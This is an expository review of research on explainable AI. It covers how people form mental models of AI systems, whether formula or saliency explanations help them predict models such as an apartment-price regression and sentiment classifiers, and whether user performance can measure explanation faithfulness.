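Users' mental models became a concern of a large research programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* by Clancey, who took part in the programme, it ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to help people understand, trust and manage AI systems. One team concluded that people invent wildly mistaken mental models of AI systems, which are often hard to dislodge. This is a general impression from several years of work and doesn't establish how often explanations fail to correct such beliefs.

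An older experiment, on software that predicted whether office workers were available, suggests one reason false beliefs can survive many contradictions. Kulesza and colleagues report that when users met evidence against their mental models, they often tried to fit it into what they already believed.

*Tell Me More?* also describes incorrect mental models as hard to change, but its evidence for this is limited. AuPair did not explain its choices during the five days, so the study shows only that using it did not correct people's beliefs. A good explanation on the third day might have helped. EluciDebug provided explanations throughout, but the researchers tested its users only once, at the end, so they could not observe whether anyone gave up a false belief.

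Users have to guess even more about how conversational AI systems work. One user may believe that a company's chatbot only recognises keywords, while another expects it to look up answers in her account records. Explanations can also encourage people to think of such systems as human. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which both computer science students and people without that training attributed human-like thinking to AI systems after reading explanations of their behaviour. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the 1 is also in ordinary language.

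## Whether people could predict an apartment-price model

Kulesza and colleagues judged people's mental models mostly from what those people said about the software. A more direct test is to ask people what a system will do and compare their guesses with what it does. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran this test on models that estimate the selling prices of New York apartments. They also checked whether people made better use of a model they could predict. Four experiments with 3,800 people showed no sign that they did, and seeing how a model worked sometimes made people worse at correcting its mistakes.

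### Two formulas, shown or hidden

The researchers fitted two linear regressions to sales on Manhattan's Upper West Side from 2013 to 2015. The simpler one used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For one apartment with a single bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000. The apartment had sold for $925,000. The other model kept these three figures and added terms for six more features, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. The researchers rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose typical apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions matched. On these apartments, the groups saw the same predictions and differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

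The first experiment had 1,250 participants from an online work platform, randomly assigned to five groups of about 250. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. Two groups used the two-feature model and two used the eight-feature model. In each pair, one group saw the formula with its dollar amounts, while the other saw only which features the model used. The fifth group had no model.

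The formula is a perfectly faithful explanation because it is the model's entire computation, apart from the rounding. It is also fully sound and complete, whereas Kulesza and colleagues' paper explanations could only come close.

After practising on ten apartments, each participant with a model did the following for 12 new ones:

1. Guess what the model will predict.
2. See the model's prediction.
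3. Estimate what the apartment actually sold for.

If *m* is the model's prediction, *g* the guess at it and *p* the participant's own price estimate, then

simulation error = |*m* − *g*|

deviation = |*m* − *p*|

The first ten apartments were typical, and on these the model was more accurate on average than the participants. A small deviation from the model's price was therefore usually sensible, although the model could still be wrong by hundreds of thousands of dollars. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. A large deviation on these showed that a participant had corrected the mistake, but not necessarily that they knew why the model had made it.

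| Outcome | Result of the first experiment |
|---|---|
| Predicting the model on typical apartments | Best with the two-feature formula visible, worst with the eight-feature formula visible |
| Following the model on typical apartments | No significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model |
| Correcting the model on unusual apartments | For one apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price; for the other, no significant difference in deviation |

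A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave very similar results. The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports that in the first experiment, the average simulation error differed by $129,000 between the best and worst groups. The average error of people's own price estimates differed by only about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average selling price. People's ability to predict the model therefore varied a great deal, with little effect on how well they priced typical apartments.

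### Why the formula helped with one task and hurt another

Someone who sees that the two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot can work out its answer with simple arithmetic. The eight-feature formula requires much more calculation, and its negative weight for the total number of rooms may have looked like a mistake. People who saw this formula predicted the model's answers less well than people who saw no formula and had only the practice examples. Both formulas were equally faithful, so people can fail to predict a model because its explanation is too hard to use, even if everything in it is true.

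The most revealing apartment was one the researchers invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives a price of $1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000, so the formula adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that people in a one-bedroom apartment are unlikely to need. Participants who could see the formula still estimated the price at $1.48 million on average.

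The participants had the information they needed to spot the problem. The researchers had used the same formula to design the unusual apartments, because its large figure for bathrooms showed where the model would go wrong. But the researchers were looking for inputs that would make the model fail, while the participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the participants' mistake. One is information overload, in which the displayed figures distracted people from the odd layout. The other is that people anchored on their own guess at the model's prediction, which stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. Participants who could calculate the model's answer had an inflated figure in front of them. Those who could not see the formula guessed lower, apparently because they wrongly assumed that the model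 would allow for the odd layout, and this assumption may have led them to more realistic prices.

The third experiment asked 1,000 people to estimate all 12 prices before they saw any model, and then to revise their estimates. This time, seeing a formula did not make people worse at correcting the inflated predictions. The experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

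weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

The measure of how far people moved towards the model's figure is 1 for someone who adopts that figure and 0.5 for someone who moves halfway to it. It did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model, and it did not change significantly when the researchers labelled the hidden model "Human Expert".

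In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model without first guessing its predictions. Again, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated prices, so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation. But the difference disappeared among participants who saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

This fits the idea of information overload without proving it. The visible formula contained only three dollar amounts, which is not much information. The warning also included an instruction to take the layout into account, which might have improved people's estimates whatever had caused the mistake. Another possible explanation is that a price seems more justified when people can see how the model calculated it, but the evidence for that is slight. People reported a little more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in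 the hidden eight-feature one in the first experiment, but not significantly more in the second.

All the results about large errors come from three apartments, two of them invented, and all three depend on the same figure for bathrooms. People might notice other kinds of mistake more easily when they can see the formula. The participants were members of the public working with one kind of model. Estate agents might have reacted differently to a tiny apartment with three bathrooms.

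The participants with the two-feature model also had more information about each apartment than the model used. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* calls this the "broken leg problem", after an old example about a model that predicts how often people go to the cinema. Someone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore the model's prediction. But they have to notice that the injury matters, and a formula that leaves it out may draw attention away from it. The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until they ask for it.

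### Which explanations help people predict a classifier

No such short formula is available for a neural network, so people have to rely on partial explanations. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation helped 32 university students predict the outputs of neural networks. The networks either classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000.

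LIME gave weights to the most important words or facts. Anchor gave a short rule under which the output would very probably stay the same. The decision boundary method showed small edits that would change the output. The prototype method used its own neural network to classify each case by its most similar known example, which it showed to the user. The composite method combined all four.

In one kind of test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made predictions for the same new cases again. In the other kind, they saw a case and the model's output and predicted its output for an altered version of the case, once without explanations and once with them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when explanations were added. The first two columns group the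 responses by subject, and the last two group the same responses by kind of test.

| Method | Income records | Film reviews | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME's 11.3 points on income records and the prototype method's 9.5 points on altered cases. Even these may be due to chance, because at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 comparisons would look significant if none of the explanations worked. The study collected 2,166 responses, but they came from only 39 sets of tests, and most of the estimates could be wrong by about ten points in either direction. Any benefits from the other methods were therefore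 too small for the experiment to detect reliably, which doesn't show that those methods are useless.

An explanation can be true and still not help people predict a model's output. In one example, a network had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that the network would very probably also classify similar sentences containing this word as positive. When the researchers changed several words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", the output became negative. The rule might have been accurate, but it covered only sentences that contained "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the new one. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses correctly predicted the new output.

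The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. The study found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For film reviews, the change in accuracy associated with a rating of 5 rather than 4 was somewhere between a fall of 2.9 points and a rise of 5.2. The composite got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions. A developer who asked users which explanation method they found most informative could therefore choose one that did not help them predict the model's output.

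Training in data science does not seem to prevent this mistake. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists over-trusted and misused two tools. One was SHAP, which explains a model's outputs with Shapley values. The other was InterpretML's version of generalized additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. Like the apartment formulas, these contributions show how the model actually computes its output, so false explanations cannot be the only reason for the misuse.

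### Explanations that make people accept advice

In practice, people usually want to predict a model so that they know when to take its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out a weakness in earlier studies that found explanations improved people's decisions. In those studies, the AI was better at the task than the people were, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their accuracy. One of the paper's examples is the apartment model, where the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone.

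The researchers chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and tested 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and level of confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the recommendation and confidence reached 89%, while those who also saw words highlighted by LIME reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, compared with showing only the recommendation and confidence.

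This small overall difference combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. But when the AI was wrong about the book reviews, people who saw an explanation did five points better than those who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were obvious, so people learned to rely on it less.

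The explanations of the law questions were not based on how the AI worked. A researcher condensed the explanations of the right answers from a test preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong ones. If people accept more wrong answers after reading such arguments, they found them persuasive, but they cannot have learned anything about the AI from them.

Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by also giving reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the uncertain recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI helped only if they then found the right answer themselves, and they had no warning when the AI was confident but wrong.

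Some newer evidence is encouraging. In a 2026 experiment by Palod and colleagues, most of the extra answers that people accepted after reading an unrelated model's arguments were correct. An argument may help someone check an answer, since a false conclusion can be hard to defend. It could do this whether or not it reflects how the first model reached its answer.

Afroogh and colleagues respond to such problems by separating trust from reliance. They define trust as psychological confidence in a system, and reliance as practical dependence based on consistent, checkable results, which does not require understanding the mechanism. They cite Hoffman's review of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, which found most explanations too shallow to help users make sense of the system. Systems that adapted their explanations through interaction improved understanding the most but were the least common. The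 beer experiment partly supports the emphasis on results, since showing a confidence figure improved accuracy as much as highlighting words did. But a user who relies on a system's past record can still miss an unusual case, as the apartment study showed.

### Whether users' performance can measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg object to judging faithfulness by how well users do their tasks. They imagine a system that highlights content words when a model is right and punctuation when it is wrong. If a film-review classifier were right about 84 reviews in 100, a user who had learned this pattern would get all 100 right by accepting the classifier's answer when content words were highlighted and reversing it when punctuation was. Yet every highlight would misrepresent what the classifier used.

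The objection is right about accuracy on the task, because neither a gain in accuracy nor the lack of one shows whether an explanation is faithful. The apartment formulas, for example, were true but did not make people's price estimates more accurate.

Trust and acceptance are no better measures, since people can trust a false explanation or accept advice because of an unrelated argument. Ratings have the same weakness. Jacovi and Goldberg note that people who understood a model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with the reasons people think a model should have, because an explanation must cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

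Asking people to predict the model's output is more promising, because the right answer is whatever the model does, even when the model is wrong. But a careless version of this test would wrongly pass Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights, which mark content words when the classifier is right and punctuation when it is wrong. Suppose people see each review with its highlights and predict the classifier's output, and the classifier is wrong on half of the reviews. Someone who can always tell whether a review is positive, but cannot tell when the classifier is wrong, would predict half of the outputs correctly without highlights. With highlights, the same person would predict every output correctly by giving the true answer when content words are marked and the opposite when punctuation is marked.

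Hase and Bansal's test on new cases avoids this problem because students saw explanations for the examples they studied but not for the cases they had to predict. Students would learn nothing about the classifier's output on one set of reviews from random highlights on another. In the test with altered cases, students already knew the true answer and the model's output for the original case, so a signal that the original output was wrong would not have helped them.

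The researchers also used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. Otherwise, people can predict an accurate model's outputs by working out the right answers themselves. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, likewise notes that if a model is usually right, an explanation with no information about its internals can still help people predict it. *ALMANACS* also draws its test questions from a different range of cases than its explained examples, so that a predictor cannot succeed just by finding a similar case.

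| What researchers measure | How a false explanation could improve it | How a true explanation could fail to |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | It reveals when the model is wrong, as the punctuation does | People overlook an unusual case |
| Trust or acceptance of advice | It is persuasive | It exposes a weakness in the model |
| Prediction of the case explained | It reveals when the model is wrong | It is too hard to apply |
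| Prediction of new cases | It happens to imply the right outputs | It is too hard to apply, or does not cover them |

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection therefore does not apply to tests in which people predict new cases, provided that researchers also measure how well people predict without explanations. There is some direct evidence that results on such tests depend on faithfulness. In the line-chart experiment by Baer and colleagues, more accurate highlights improved people's predictions of new cases, though not proportionally.

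Even so, prediction tests only what an explanation implies about behaviour, so it would not show that Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook account of addition is unfaithful. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the explanation may be unfaithful or people may struggle to apply it. The eight-feature apartment formula would fail such a test if researchers took people's poor predictions as proof that it was unfaithful. To distinguish between these causes, they could give the formula to a computer, which would apply it without difficulty.

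Bansal and colleagues warn that a test of prediction can favour the wrong explanations for people who care mainly about decisions. In the first apartment experiment, the group that saw the two-feature formula predicted the model best, but its average estimate for the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was also the closest to the model's inflated price.
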